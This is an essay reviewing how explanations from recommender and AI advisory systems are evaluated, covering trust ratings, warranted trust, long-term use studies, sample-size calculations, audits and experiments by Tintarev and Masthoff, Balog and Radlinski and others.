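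They would measure utility, or how much better people do a task with the explanation than without it. For example, a developer might have to say why a model made a particular error, or discover that it recognises wolves by the snow around them. A loan applicant might have to work out what to change to get a better decision. In a test of an advisory system like Reiter's medical one, users would accept or reject its recommendations, and the experimenter would count correct decisions. They would measure trust only in long-term studies of the whole system in real use.

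This is mostly persuasive as a guide to evaluation, but some of the proposed tasks are themselves proxies. In one, users predict what a model will do with new inputs, which is close to the task that gave misleading results in Buçinca and colleagues' first experiment. That task would be a fair test of explanations meant to help people predict the model, but it would be no better than a questionnaire for testing explanations meant to help people overrule it.

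### The case for measuring it

Reiter's point that professionals will not use systems they distrust is a good reason to measure trust. An explanation that would expose every mistake doesn't help patients if their doctors won't use the system. Reiter gives no data for his claim, but elsewhere in the paper he mentions Kahneman's observation that doctors have been reluctant to use statistical models for diagnosis, even when the models worked well, because the models weigh evidence in a way that feels unnatural to them.

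Observing behaviour cannot simply replace the questionnaire, because people may follow a system for reasons other than trust. A nurse may follow it because the hospital requires it, and a clerk because there is no time to do otherwise. Scharowski and colleagues point out that if trust is an attitude, studies that record only reliance do not measure it. An evaluator who saw only that everyone followed the advice would miss that users resented it and would stop following it as soon as they could.

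Ratings also show how an explanation feels to use. In the chess experiment, the researchers guessed that the blurred screen annoyed people, and a follow-up question could have tested this. Buçinca and colleagues have good reason to be sceptical of ratings, but they call them a valuable complement to measures of performance. They acknowledge that experiments with realistic tasks are expensive and could slow the field down.

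The low cost of collecting ratings is a good reason to use them for early decisions, such as dropping a draft that nobody can follow. It is a weaker reason to use them to choose between two finished explanations, because Buçinca and colleagues found that ratings favored the less helpful one in that kind of comparison.

### Scoring trust by whether the system deserves it

Both sides could accept a measure that counts trust as a success only when it is justified. Scharowski and colleagues adopt a distinction that Jacovi and others proposed in 2021 between warranted trust, which matches how trustworthy the system is, and unwarranted trust, which does not. Distrust of an untrustworthy system is also warranted. Jacovi and others conclude that explanations should aim to increase trust in trustworthy AI or distrust in untrustworthy AI, so lower trust can be a success.

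To measure whether explanations help users tell good systems from bad ones, an experimenter can have people rate their trust in one of each. In a hypothetical example, users give both systems a 3 out of 5 without explanations. With explanation A, they give both a 4. With explanation B, they give the good system 3.5 and the bad one 2. A designer who wanted to increase trust would choose A, because average trust is 4 with A and 2.75 with B. But only B helps users tell the systems apart, since they rate the good one 1.5 points higher.

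The same calculation works for accurate and inaccurate outputs of a single system. In Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, trust differed by 0.44 points between accurate and inaccurate scores. Explanations had almost no relation to trust in either case, so they did not make trust noticeably more warranted.

Scoring trust this way is much less convenient, because the experimenter again needs to know which outputs are right, just as in a test of scrutability. It is also unclear what rating a system deserves if it is right 86% of the time, so the scores allow comparisons but can't show that people trust a system the right amount. Asking people to estimate how often the system is right helps with this. Davis and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants overestimated a system's accuracy, predicting that it would be correct in 67.3% of cases when it was correct in only 42.9%.

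A system's trustworthiness depends on more than accuracy. The Jian scale includes items on deception and integrity, and no set of test cases can show whether a symptom checker steers patients away from hospital to save money.

A user can trust a system exactly as much as its accuracy warrants and still not know which of its recommendations are wrong. For example, a doctor who knows that a system's diagnoses are right 86% of the time still doesn't know whether the diagnosis in front of her is one of the 14% that are wrong.

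## Long-term use as a measure of trust

Reiter thinks it is better to measure how explanations affect long-term use than to give users a questionnaire. He doesn't explain why in his post, but one good reason is that a questionnaire records someone's opinion of a system at one moment, often after less than an hour of use.

Long-term use measures trust through behaviour. A doctor can tick "I am confident in the system" with little effort or risk, but using the system for every patient takes time, and she may have to answer for its mistakes. Over several months, she also learns how some of its diagnoses turned out. If she is still using it by then, she has probably seen it fail and decided to carry on.

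Long-term use is also much harder to measure. Zhong and Negre (2024), in *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems*, write that users' loyalty to a recommender can reflect their trust, but that measuring loyalty takes a long experiment. In their own study of explanations for film recommendations, they instead asked people to rate their trust from 1 to 5 in an online questionnaire, which was open for a week and received 147 responses.

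### Designing the study

The experimenter gives explanations to a random half of the users and the same recommendations without explanations to the rest. Each person should stay in one group throughout. *T-REX* (2026) reports a test of grocery recommendations at Amazon, unrelated to explanations, that randomised customers rather than sessions because this gave more statistical power. A study of trust has a stronger reason to randomise by person, because someone who sees explanations in one session but not the next can't form an opinion of a system that explains itself.

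In a hospital, doctors discuss cases, so what one of them learns from an explanation may reach colleagues who never see any. The experimenter can avoid this by randomising whole hospitals, but that requires more participants, because doctors who work together tend to behave alike. The sample has to grow by this factor:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of doctors per hospital, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in use that lies between hospitals. With 30 doctors per hospital and an ICC of 0.05, the study needs 2.45 times as many doctors.

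To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study that randomises individuals needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

In this formula, p is the share of users who return and d is the difference the experimenter hopes to detect. If 60% of users normally return the next month, detecting a rise to 65% takes about 1,500 people per group, while detecting a rise to 61% takes about 38,000. If the experimenter randomises hospitals, detecting even the larger rise takes about 3,800 doctors, or about 125 hospitals, per group.

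Online services can study far more people. Pinterest tested a change to its recommendations, again unrelated to explanations, on about 12 million users per group for two months. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), clicks on revisited content rose by about 1%.

The study must also last long enough for users to find out about mistakes. Suppose a doctor gets ten recommendations a week from a system that is right 95% of the time, so she receives a wrong one about every two weeks. If one in five of these mistakes is later discovered, perhaps because the patient returns, she learns of a mistake about every ten weeks. In a six-month study, she would learn of only two or three. A study of a film recommender can be much shorter, because a viewer knows by the end of the evening whether she liked the film.

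During the study, the system logs what users do:

| Measure | Calculation | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Return rate | Users active in a later month, divided by all users assigned to the group | Work schedules, holidays |
| Acceptance | Recommendations followed, divided by recommendations shown | Easier or harder cases |
| Overrides | Recommendations replaced with the user's own decision, divided by recommendations shown | Facts that only the user knows |
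| Opening of explanations | Explanations opened, divided by explanations offered | Curiosity, a badly placed button |
| Abandonment | Time until a user stops for good | Leaving the job or the service |

The acceptance rate is misleading on its own because people who distrust a system may stop using it. If 60 doctors accept 90% of recommendations and 40 sceptical colleagues accept 40%, the overall rate is 70%, assuming each doctor sees the same number. If the sceptics then stop using the system, the rate rises to 90%, although nobody has come to trust the system more. The experimenter therefore also has to report how many of the original users are left.

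### Explanations on streaming and news services

The clearest recent evidence comes from a randomised test at Netflix. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this five-week test on tens of millions of members who used the mobile app. Some members saw short explanations written by a language model, each comparing a recommended title to one the member already knew. The others saw no explanations.

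With explanations, viewing of titles members had not watched before rose by 0.2%, and sessions in which they found something to play rose by 0.3%. Both increases were statistically significant, and Kong and colleagues call them small but meaningful at Netflix's scale.

The explanations were also supposed to build trust, but the paper reports only the measures its authors judged most relevant to discovering new titles, and gives no figures for trust or for how many members kept their subscriptions. Members may have played more because they trusted the recommendations, or because a well-written sentence made a title sound appealing, which would show persuasiveness rather than trust. An effect of this size on loyalty would also be hard to detect. By the formula above, detecting a rise in the return rate from 60% to 60.12% takes about 2.7 million people per group.

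Two older experiments at Blendle, a Dutch service that sold individual news articles, found no effect of explanations on reading. The earlier one, by ter Hoeve and others (2017), tested whether explanations would lead people to open more articles. Users had said in a survey that they wanted explanations, but adding them to the website for 24 days had no detectable effect, according to *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025).

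*Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues, 2018) reports the later experiment, which compared two kinds of explanation. Half of the users with a personal selection of articles received plausible reasons that did not necessarily reflect the algorithm, while the other half received reasons derived from the features that had determined the ranking. Over 14 days, the groups did not differ significantly in how much they read. The company mainly wanted to be sure that the faithful explanations would not put readers off, and the researchers concluded that they were safe to use.

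Neither kind made a difference, perhaps because readers seldom looked at the explanations. The logs recorded about 3.5 explanation views for every 100 articles read, and readers who looked at any explanations saw fewer than two on average. If an explanation affects only the reading of people who open it, the average effect across all reading is about 28 times smaller than the effect on those people. Detecting this smaller effect would take about 800 times as many readers, because the required sample grows with the square of that ratio. The result is therefore weak evidence about how explanations affect people who read them.

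### Recommendations at work

Workplace studies can log whether employees follow advice that matters to their job, but the ones below did not randomly assign an explanation.

Timothy DeStefano and his co-authors ran a field experiment at a multinational fashion company with two models that advised employees on how many products to send to each store. The models were about equally good, but employees could understand only one of them, which followed explicit rules. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more of the advice from the model they could not understand, and they also did the task better with it.

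MIT Sloan's account of the study attributes this partly to "overconfident troubleshooting". When the rule-based model recommended something surprising, employees looked for faults in its reasoning and then accepted less of its advice. Seeing a system's reasoning can therefore lead people to reject more recommendations without choosing the right ones to reject. But the experiment compared two different models, so it cannot isolate the effect of adding an explanation to one of them.

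*Believing in Analytics*, a study of the clothing retailer Zara by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, only observed how closely managers followed a system that recommended prices for clearance sales, using records from seven sales campaigns. Managers overrode the system more often when they had too many recommendations to check, according to IESE Business School, so an override may reflect a lack of time rather than a considered objection. When Zara later gave managers feedback on their revenue in a form that was easier to interpret, those who had overridden the system most began to follow it more. This feedback was about the managers' results, not the reasons for each price, and other things may have changed between campaigns.

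Medical override rates can be weaker evidence for explanations than they appear. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that clinicians overrode 73.9% of diagnoses with minimal transparency, 49.3% with moderate transparency and 14.9% with high transparency. However, its counts for minimal transparency, 99 of 157 cases, give a rate of 63.1%.

The language model that made the diagnoses also set the transparency level, partly based on how much supporting data the patient's record contained. Well-supported diagnoses are more likely to be right, so clinicians would have had reason to override them less often even without an explanation. To separate the effect of transparency from that of supporting data, an experimenter would have to take equally well-supported diagnoses and randomly vary how much of the reasoning clinicians see.

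### How trust changes after mistakes

The argument for measuring long-term use assumes that people learn from a system's mistakes. Laboratory studies with repeated decisions suggest that this depends on whether anyone tells them about the mistakes.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an adviser, usually a language model. In the conversations before the last one, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group.

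When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the wrong model 48% of the time and the right one 38%. Jones and colleagues do not interpret this difference as a real advantage for the wrong model. People who could not check the answers themselves had no way to tell that they were getting bad advice.

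Participants tended to rely heavily on the model from the beginning, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of errors. If this also holds in everyday use, explanations can increase new users' trust only slightly, and a long study is mainly useful for finding out what happens after the system fails.

One of the experiments also compared the conversations with a bare statement of the model's answer. The conversations were substantially more persuasive, but a good record did not increase their influence significantly more than it increased the influence of the bare answers. This is the closest the experiments come to comparing advice with and without reasons. Everything took place within five short conversations, so the results may not hold for people who use a system for months.

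Trust can recover as well as fall. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people trusted the AI less after longer runs of misleading explanations (correlation −0.28) and more after longer runs of correct ones (0.32). In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), a study of human advisers who worked with or without AI support, whether the adviser made errors affected people's trust and willingness to use that adviser again more than how the AI was involved.

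*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a procedure that a longer study could use to track these changes. The user first decides alone, then sees the AI's prediction and its confidence and makes a final decision. After learning whether they and the AI were each right, the user rates their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. An experimenter could ask for this rating once a week and use the logs to track changes between ratings.

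The logs can show whether users learn where a system fails, which an average trust score cannot. Suppose Reiter's doctor discovers that the system misses fevers that are not in the record. If the explanation helps her understand the cause, she should start overriding the system for patients with a fever and keep accepting its other diagnoses. If it doesn't, she may override everything for a few weeks and then return to her old habits. Her average acceptance rate over six months could be the same in both cases.

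### What use cannot show

Habit or a lack of alternatives, like an employer's orders, can keep people using a system they don't trust. A low return rate doesn't prove distrust either, because even an excellent explanation wouldn't keep people using a system that takes too many clicks. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study, 16 of 20 participants said that clinicians would not use a tool unless it was simple and worked with their existing records.

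Random assignment deals with some of these problems. If both groups of doctors have to use the system, the requirement cannot explain a difference in use between them, although it may leave so little variation that no difference appears. Random assignment does not help with persuasive explanations, because the persuasion is an effect of the explanation itself. An explanation that makes every recommendation sound convincing could raise acceptance for years while users overlook the mistakes.

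Researchers can test whether users notice mistakes by planting known errors, as in a test of scrutability, and counting how many users reject. A film service could do this with little risk, for example by recommending a title because of its similarity to a film the member has never watched. Doing the same with real patients would be dangerous, so *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used a physical simulation. The researchers wrote all the recommendations, some of which contained extreme doses of fluid or of drugs that raise blood pressure. They caution that doctors may stop such extreme recommendations more often than less obvious errors.

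When a study measures trust by long-term use, planted errors may themselves lower that trust if users notice them. The experimenter should therefore plant the same errors in both groups, or plant them only at the end of the study.

Auditing uses the system's real mistakes. Suppose users accept 9,000 of 10,000 recommendations. Experts who don't know what the users decided check a random sample of 300 accepted recommendations and find that 27, or 9%, are wrong. That suggests users accepted about 810 mistakes, with a margin of error of roughly 300.

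The experts also need to check rejected recommendations to find out what share of the mistakes users caught. If 54 out of 100 rejected recommendations were wrong, users caught about 540 mistakes among the 1,000 they rejected. The system then made about 1,350 mistakes in total, and users accepted 60% of them. A hospital that looked only at the logs would have seen a 90% acceptance rate and might have taken it as a sign of success.

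Netflix already does something similar for the text of its explanations. Every week during the test, at least three people rated each of about 300 explanations, including some that the company's automatic checker had rejected. This audit can find a misleading sentence, but it does not show whether members would have noticed it.

A third check is to measure outcomes, such as how many patients end up with the right diagnosis. In the fashion company, employees accepted more advice from the model they couldn't understand and did their task better with it. Blendle could measure outcomes by refunds, which readers could request if an article disappointed them. More refunds after faithful or invented explanations would have suggested that those explanations made the articles sound better than they were, but ter Hoeve and colleagues reported only what people read and which explanations they opened.

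Average outcomes can still hide rare but serious mistakes. In *NLG Evaluation* (2026), Reiter argues that a medical language model is unacceptable if it gives good output in 99.9% of cases and harmful output in the other 0.1%. Most of its users might never see a harmful answer, so their continued use would reveal little about this risk.

### Why researchers rarely measure impact

In a 2026 symposium paper, Reiter reviews how researchers have tested language generation systems since 1990. None of the 25 papers at the field's main conference in 1990 contained a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. Researchers now expect experiments, but Reiter finds very little evaluation of real-world impact, meaning how using a system changes the results an organisation cares about.

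He blames the research culture for poor evaluation in general. Many researchers feel pressure to publish many papers, and reviewers often show little interest in whether an experiment is rigorous or measures the right thing. This encourages what he calls "quick and dirty" evaluations. He does not apply the argument specifically to long-term use, but a researcher under such pressure has little reason to spend a year on one trial. Medical researchers measure impact much more often, and he thinks this may be because their work has long affected real people.

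A company must build explanations before it can test their effect on its users, and practical obstacles can prevent this. The news recommendation engineers in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) mostly liked the idea of explanations, but several had not built them because other projects came first or they lacked time or suitable data infrastructure.

Companies that can run large tests have an incentive to publish favourable results. Reiter warns that AI companies fund much of the research on evaluation and want their systems to do well. A university team may be freer to report that an explanation failed, but it seldom has millions of users or access to a hospital's logs.

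Reiter cites a 2026 study by Bean and others as an example of what researchers miss when they test without real users. Language models did well on health questions when they received a written scenario or talked to a simulated patient. They did much worse with real people, who often described the problem in a confused way.

He expects impact studies to become much more important by 2036, as more people use the technology. He mentions randomised trials, A/B tests, before-and-after comparisons and observational studies as possible designs. He thinks most evaluations will probably still use simpler and cheaper methods, but hopes a significant number will measure what happens in the real world.

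## How one purpose can work against another

In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), an early study of film recommendations, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl judged explanations by how much they moved users towards watching a film. According to Tintarev and Masthoff, explanations that named a user's favourite actor or actress were strongly persuasive in that study, although responses varied widely. The study did not examine whether the explanations led people to films they enjoyed.

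Bilgic and Mooney took up that question for books in *Explaining Recommendations* (2005), with the measure described earlier:

error = rating from the explanation − rating after trying the item

A positive error means the explanation made the item seem better than it was. Reading whole books would have taken too long, so participants read online reviews before giving their second rating.

### How an explanation can persuade and mislead

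The following numbers are invented. Someone rates four films from 1 to 7 and is willing to watch any film she rates 5 or higher. The first row shows the rating she would give each film after watching it, and each of the other rows shows the rating she expects to give after reading one of three explanations.

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Mean error | Mean size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
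| After watching | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | | |
| Chart of other viewers' ratings | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | +1.75 | 1.75 |
| Accurate description | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Misleading description | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The chart is the most persuasive because it makes her willing to watch all four films, but she will dislike two of them. The accurate description persuades her to watch only the two she will enjoy. A service that counted clicks would therefore choose the chart, while one that asked viewers afterwards whether they liked the films would choose the accurate description.

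The misleading description gives a badly wrong impression of every film, yet its mean error is zero because two overestimates cancel out two underestimates. Tintarev and Masthoff warn about this and recommend averaging the sizes of the errors, ignoring their signs. Bilgic and Mooney addressed the problem by also measuring the correlation between the first and second ratings, which in this example is 0.95 for the accurate description and −0.8 for the misleading one.

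Correlation can also miss overselling. It is 0.73 for the chart, which oversold two films by three points each, and it would be a perfect 1 for an explanation that added two points to every film.

The mean size of the errors counts overselling and underselling as equally bad. In earlier work, Tintarev and Masthoff found that users considered overestimates less helpful than underestimates, especially for expensive products. An evaluator should therefore report the direction of the errors as well as their size.

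### Four experiments with films and cameras

Tintarev and Masthoff expected people to make better decisions if explanations covered the features they cared about. They tested this in four experiments with university staff and students, who each saw one of three kinds of explanation.

The simplest kind of explanation reported only how popular the item was. For films, it might say that the film was in the Internet Movie Database's top 100, and for cameras it showed a bar chart of customer reviews. A standard description gave features such as a film's genre and director, or a camera's price, brand and type. A personalised description gave the features that the participant had said were most important. For films, it also related the genre to the participant's preferences.

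Participants rated each item from 1 to 7 before and after trying it, and also rated the explanation. The researchers picked items at random rather than picking ones participants would probably like, so a good explanation sometimes had to discourage people. In the first three experiments, participants "tried" the items by reading Amazon reviews. In the fourth, they watched short films of 3 to 30 minutes.

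| | Films, reviews (46 people) | Films, reviews (33 people) | Cameras, reviews (47 people) | Short films, watched (48 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean size of error (lower is better)** | | | | |
| Popularity | 1.38 | – | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| Standard description | 1.14 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.78 |
| Personalised description | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.88 | 1.69 |
| **Rating of the explanation, from 1 to 7** | | | | |
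| Popularity | 2.38 | – | 2.83 | 2.55 |
| Standard description | 2.50 | 2.72 | 2.38 | 3.51 |
| Personalised description | 3.09 | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.21 |
| **Declined to rate the item from the explanation** | | | | |
| Popularity | 8.8% | 55.6% | 23.9% | 28.9% |
| Standard description | 7.2% | 4.3% | 16.7% | 7.0% |
| Personalised description | 3.1% | 15.2% | 1.6% | 11.4% |

The researchers left the popularity group out of their analysis of the second experiment because most people in that group clicked through too quickly or dropped out.

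In the first three experiments, people liked the personalised descriptions better than the standard ones but judged the items less accurately with them. The camera experiment gives the clearest evidence, because both differences were statistically significant. With the standard description, almost 45% of the camera ratings did not change after people read the reviews.

This pattern did not appear in the fourth experiment. Errors were about equally large with both kinds of description, and people liked the personalised ones slightly less. The researchers think this was because the personalised descriptions often named actors, and few participants recognised the actors in these short films.

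Personalised descriptions led to significantly larger errors than standard ones in only one of Tintarev and Masthoff's four experiments, and that one compared people's expectations of a camera with reviews rather than with experience of it. Their conclusion that personalisation was clearly detrimental to decisions in most cases is therefore stronger than their results justify. But the camera experiment does show that an explanation can please people more while informing them less.

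People judged cameras less well when they saw the features they had asked for than when they saw the standard description of price, brand and type, a combination that received only 8% of participants' votes. Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that users may not always know what information they need. With films, many participants chose actors as the most important feature, but a favourite actor may have only a minor role or perform badly. Naming a favourite actor may have been so persuasive in Herlocker and colleagues' study because it gives people a reason to watch a film without telling them much about whether it is good.

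The researchers also expected the bar charts to oversell the cameras, as Bilgic and Mooney had found with charts that leaned towards positive ratings. Of the 370 reviews behind the charts, 326 were good. But participants who saw the charts initially rated the cameras 0.77 points lower, on average, than they did after reading the Amazon reviews. Some were suspicious of charts that showed no critical reviews and took charts more seriously when a few reviewers disagreed. This doesn't prove that the charts undersold the cameras, because the other two groups also gave higher ratings after reading the Amazon reviews, which were mostly positive and may have raised everyone's second rating.

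### When people decline to judge

The results of the fourth experiment are harder to interpret because participants could answer "no opinion" instead of rating an item. People who saw only a film's popularity made the smallest errors, but they declined to rate the film in 28.9% of cases, which the average error excludes.

Tintarev and Masthoff decided to report the share of missing ratings separately rather than fill in the missing errors. They considered filling in 6, the largest error possible on a seven-point scale, but this would make an explanation that leaves people undecided look worse than one that misleads them. They also rejected 3, the largest possible error for someone who chooses the middle of the scale, because it could hide that the explanation had failed to help people form an opinion.

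A rough calculation from their averages shows how much this choice matters:

| Mean size of error | Missing ratings left out | Counted as 3 | Counted as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, standard description | 1.14 | 1.45 | 1.95 |
| Cameras, personalised description | 1.88 | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| Short films, popularity | 1.09 | 1.64 | 2.51 |
| Short films, standard description | 1.78 | 1.87 | 2.08 |
| Short films, personalised description | 1.69 | 1.84 | 2.18 |

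If missing ratings count as 6, the standard camera description loses its advantage, and popularity goes from the best explanation of short films to the worst. Counting them as 6 is probably too harsh, because a shopper with no opinion can look for more information, while one with a wrong opinion may buy the camera. The standard camera description still does better if missing ratings count as 3, but the comparison is less certain than the error figures alone suggest.

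Ratings in the middle of the scale cause a similar problem. Someone who expects a film to be a 4 can be wrong by at most three points, while someone who expects a 7 can be wrong by six. A vague explanation that leaves people at 4 can therefore appear more accurate than an informative one. Tintarev and Masthoff think this is a likely reason why popularity produced such small errors for the short films.

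The choice of items can also distort the measure. If a service offers only popular films, an explanation that praises everything will seem accurate, but it would mislead people in a more varied catalogue. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore want evaluators to publish the distribution of ratings alongside the average error.

One result from the fourth experiment does support explanations in general. Participants declined to rate a film in 35.6% of cases when they saw only its title, but in 15.9% after they read an explanation of any kind.

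### Seven aims compared

Balog and Radlinski studied all seven of Tintarev and Masthoff's aims together. They asked people to write the explanations, because an algorithm would have reflected its designers' idea of what each aim requires.

First, 240 people described the films they liked and disliked. Then 702 online workers read these descriptions and imagined recommending a film to a friend about to take a flight. They chose from a list of 20 films and explained their choice, with instructions to pursue one of the seven aims. They wrote 7,340 explanations, and other workers voted for the best ones.

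In the final step, 107 of the original 240 people rated the winning explanations. Some rated one film and its explanation at a time, others rated three together, and 65 did both on separate occasions, which produced 493 observations. For each aim, participants rated a positive and a negative statement on a scale from 1 to 4. The positive statement for persuasiveness was that the explanation "makes me want to watch this movie". For scrutability, it was that the explanation would let them give feedback on how well the system had understood their preferences. Scrutability here therefore had its older meaning of letting users correct the system.

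All seven ratings were at least moderately correlated. Ratings for persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency rose and fell together, so people who found an explanation persuasive also tended to rate it highly for trust and for helping with the decision. Scrutability and transparency were more distinct, both from these five and from each other.

The table shows average ratings for five of the aims when people rated one explanation at a time. Each row is based on about 30 observations. The last row shows ratings for a film synopsis from a search engine, included for comparison.

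| Aim given to the writer | Persuasiveness | Trust | Effectiveness | Transparency | Scrutability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 2.86 | 2.94 | 2.68 | 2.83 | 2.70 |
| Trust | 2.64 | 2.76 | 2.64 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Effectiveness | 3.27 | 3.25 | 3.12 | 3.37 | 3.13 |
| Transparency | 3.13 | 3.20 | 3.07 | 3.20 | 3.15 |
| Scrutability | 2.77 | 2.97 | 2.82 | 2.98 | 2.77 |
| None (synopsis) | 3.12 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 2.76 | 2.98 |

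Writers often failed to achieve the purpose they were writing for. Explanations written for scrutability scored 2.77 on scrutability, while those written for effectiveness scored 3.13. People who tried to persuade a friend were less persuasive than people who tried to help their friend make a good decision, and explanations written to build trust received the lowest trust ratings. When participants rated three explanations together, the differences were smaller, but explanations written for scrutability still had the lowest scrutability score (2.85).

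The explanations meant to help people decide were also the most persuasive and among the most scrutable, but the ratings may not measure scrutability well. The synopsis scored 2.98 on scrutability, higher than the explanations written for that aim, even though it contained no assumptions about the reader's taste to correct. The transparency statements worked better in this respect, since the synopsis gave no reason for the recommendation and received the lowest transparency score in the table.

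People also answered the scrutability statements least consistently, so some of scrutability's apparent independence may be measurement error. Cronbach's alpha was 0.67 for scrutability, 0.74 for trust and between 0.80 and 0.86 for the other aims. Even if scrutability and satisfaction were the same thing, we would expect a correlation of only about 0.74 between them (the square root of 0.67 × 0.81). Measurement error is unlikely to explain all of the independence, because the trust ratings were only a little more consistent and still correlated with the other four.

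The instructions given to writers may also have mattered. In a preliminary study, Balog and Radlinski tested two instructions for writing scrutable explanations. One told writers to highlight their assumptions so that their friend could correct them, and the other told them to point out aspects of the film that the friend might not like. Voters favoured explanations from the first instruction by 56% to 44%, so the researchers used that one. The second is closer to scrutability in Reiter's sense because it gives the reader grounds for rejecting the recommendation.

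Another experiment adds to the doubts about the scrutability statement. In *Input or Output*, Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2021) asked 31 people to rate six explanations from a system that recommended tweets to researchers. They reused Balog and Radlinski's positive statement about scrutability and found no significant differences between the explanations. Yet several participants wrote that one explanation, a heatmap comparing their interests with the words in a tweet, had helped them find errors behind unwanted recommendations. So small an experiment could easily have missed a real difference, but the comments described a benefit that the ratings did not show.

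### Whether correlated aims need separate tests

Studies with users are expensive, and Balog and Radlinski infer from the correlations that researchers may not need to consider all seven aims separately. They suggest that satisfaction, scrutability and transparency may be enough to cover them. This is reasonable advice for shortening a questionnaire about film recommendations, but it does not show that one aim can stand in for another when the explanation has to help people make decisions.

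Balog and Radlinski found correlations between people's impressions of explanations. They relied on impressions even when participants had already seen the film, as they had for about half of the films rated one at a time. Participants did not watch the recommended film for the study and rate it again, or have to detect a mistaken recommendation. Tintarev and Masthoff had avoided asking people how effective an explanation seemed, because the answer might overlap with satisfaction. They also measured effectiveness only after people had tried the item, because earlier judgements might overlap with persuasiveness. We would therefore expect Balog and Radlinski's ratings to correlate even if the explanations' actual effects did not.

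When researchers measured effects on decisions, they found that the aims conflicted. Participants in the camera experiment preferred the explanations that informed them less well, and participants in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment had more trust in the AI whose explanation helped them catch fewer of its mistakes.

Whether persuasion conflicts with good decisions also depends on the quality of the recommendation. An explanation that persuades someone to watch a film helps her if the film suits her and misleads her if it doesn't. The two aims will therefore appear compatible in a sample where most recommendations are good. Of the films that Balog and Radlinski's participants rated one at a time, 69% counted as good recommendations.

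Balog and Radlinski checked whether the correlations changed when people thought poorly of the film, and found no substantial difference. But for films that participants had not seen, the researchers counted a recommendation as good if participants said, after reading the explanation, that they would watch the film. A bad film would therefore have counted as a good recommendation if the explanation oversold it, so the check cannot distinguish good recommendations from bad ones with persuasive explanations.

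Even a strong correlation between actual effects would leave many individual choices wrong. Suppose satisfaction and effectiveness have a correlation of r across a large set of explanations, and both follow a normal distribution. If a designer picks two explanations at random and keeps the one with the higher satisfaction score, the chance that it is also the more effective one is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

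The designer keeps the less effective explanation about one time in five when the correlation is 0.8, and one time in three when it is 0.5.

Designers also revise explanations to raise whichever score they measure, and a correlation found before they started may no longer hold afterwards. The workers in Balog and Radlinski's study recommended films of their own choosing to an imaginary friend, so they had little reason to oversell. A company that rewards its designers for clicks gives them a reason to oversell, and the easiest way to get more clicks may be to leave out whatever would put the viewer off.

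## Where published evaluations fall short

Like companies, researchers who publish a new explanation method choose how to evaluate it, and most have not tested it with users.

### Papers that test no people

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with words such as "explain" or "interpret" in the title, and found 312 that introduced an explanation method. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked sensible. Some kind of score was computed in 58% of the papers, and 22% reported a study with users. Only 23% of the user studies, or about 16 of the 312 papers, involved experts in the relevant field.

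The share of papers with nothing but anecdotes fell during those years, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported a far lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of publications and preprints. Of these, 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested their method with people.

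That percentage is almost certainly too low. The search required "human" or "user" to come just before one of a few words, and "study" was not among them, so it would have missed abstracts that mentioned only a "user study", as well as experiments described only in the body of a paper. Some of the 18,254 papers also didn't need user tests, such as those in which scientists used explanations to make discoveries in their own field.

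Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. Nauta and colleagues' 22% is older, but it is a better estimate for new methods at leading conferences because they read every paper they counted. By either count, most researchers who propose an explanation method do not find out whether it helps anyone.

Some of the papers without human tests claimed the method was explainable by design. In others, the researchers trained the system on data from people or compared its output with labels people supplied, and did no further testing.

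Nauta and colleagues collect several better reasons from the literature for leaving users out of evaluations. Changing a few settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than anyone could test with people, and an early user study may lead researchers to abandon a promising idea. Some researchers also argue that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over ones that describe the model better.

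This last argument is a good objection to asking people which explanation they prefer, but a much weaker objection to counting the mistakes they catch. An explanation that confirms what people expected will do badly on that second test whenever the expected answer is wrong.

Researchers can reasonably stop at showing that an algorithm is faster or describes the model more accurately if that is all they claim. If they also claim that it helps users, they need evidence from users. Suh and colleagues compare this to medicine, where a company could not sell a drug based only on biological principles and tests on mice.

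### Measures that do not match the purpose

Many of the 128 papers with human tests asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable. Others asked which of two explanations was more explainable, when one had grammatical errors or flawed logic. Neither question tests whether an explanation serves a purpose someone would have for it.

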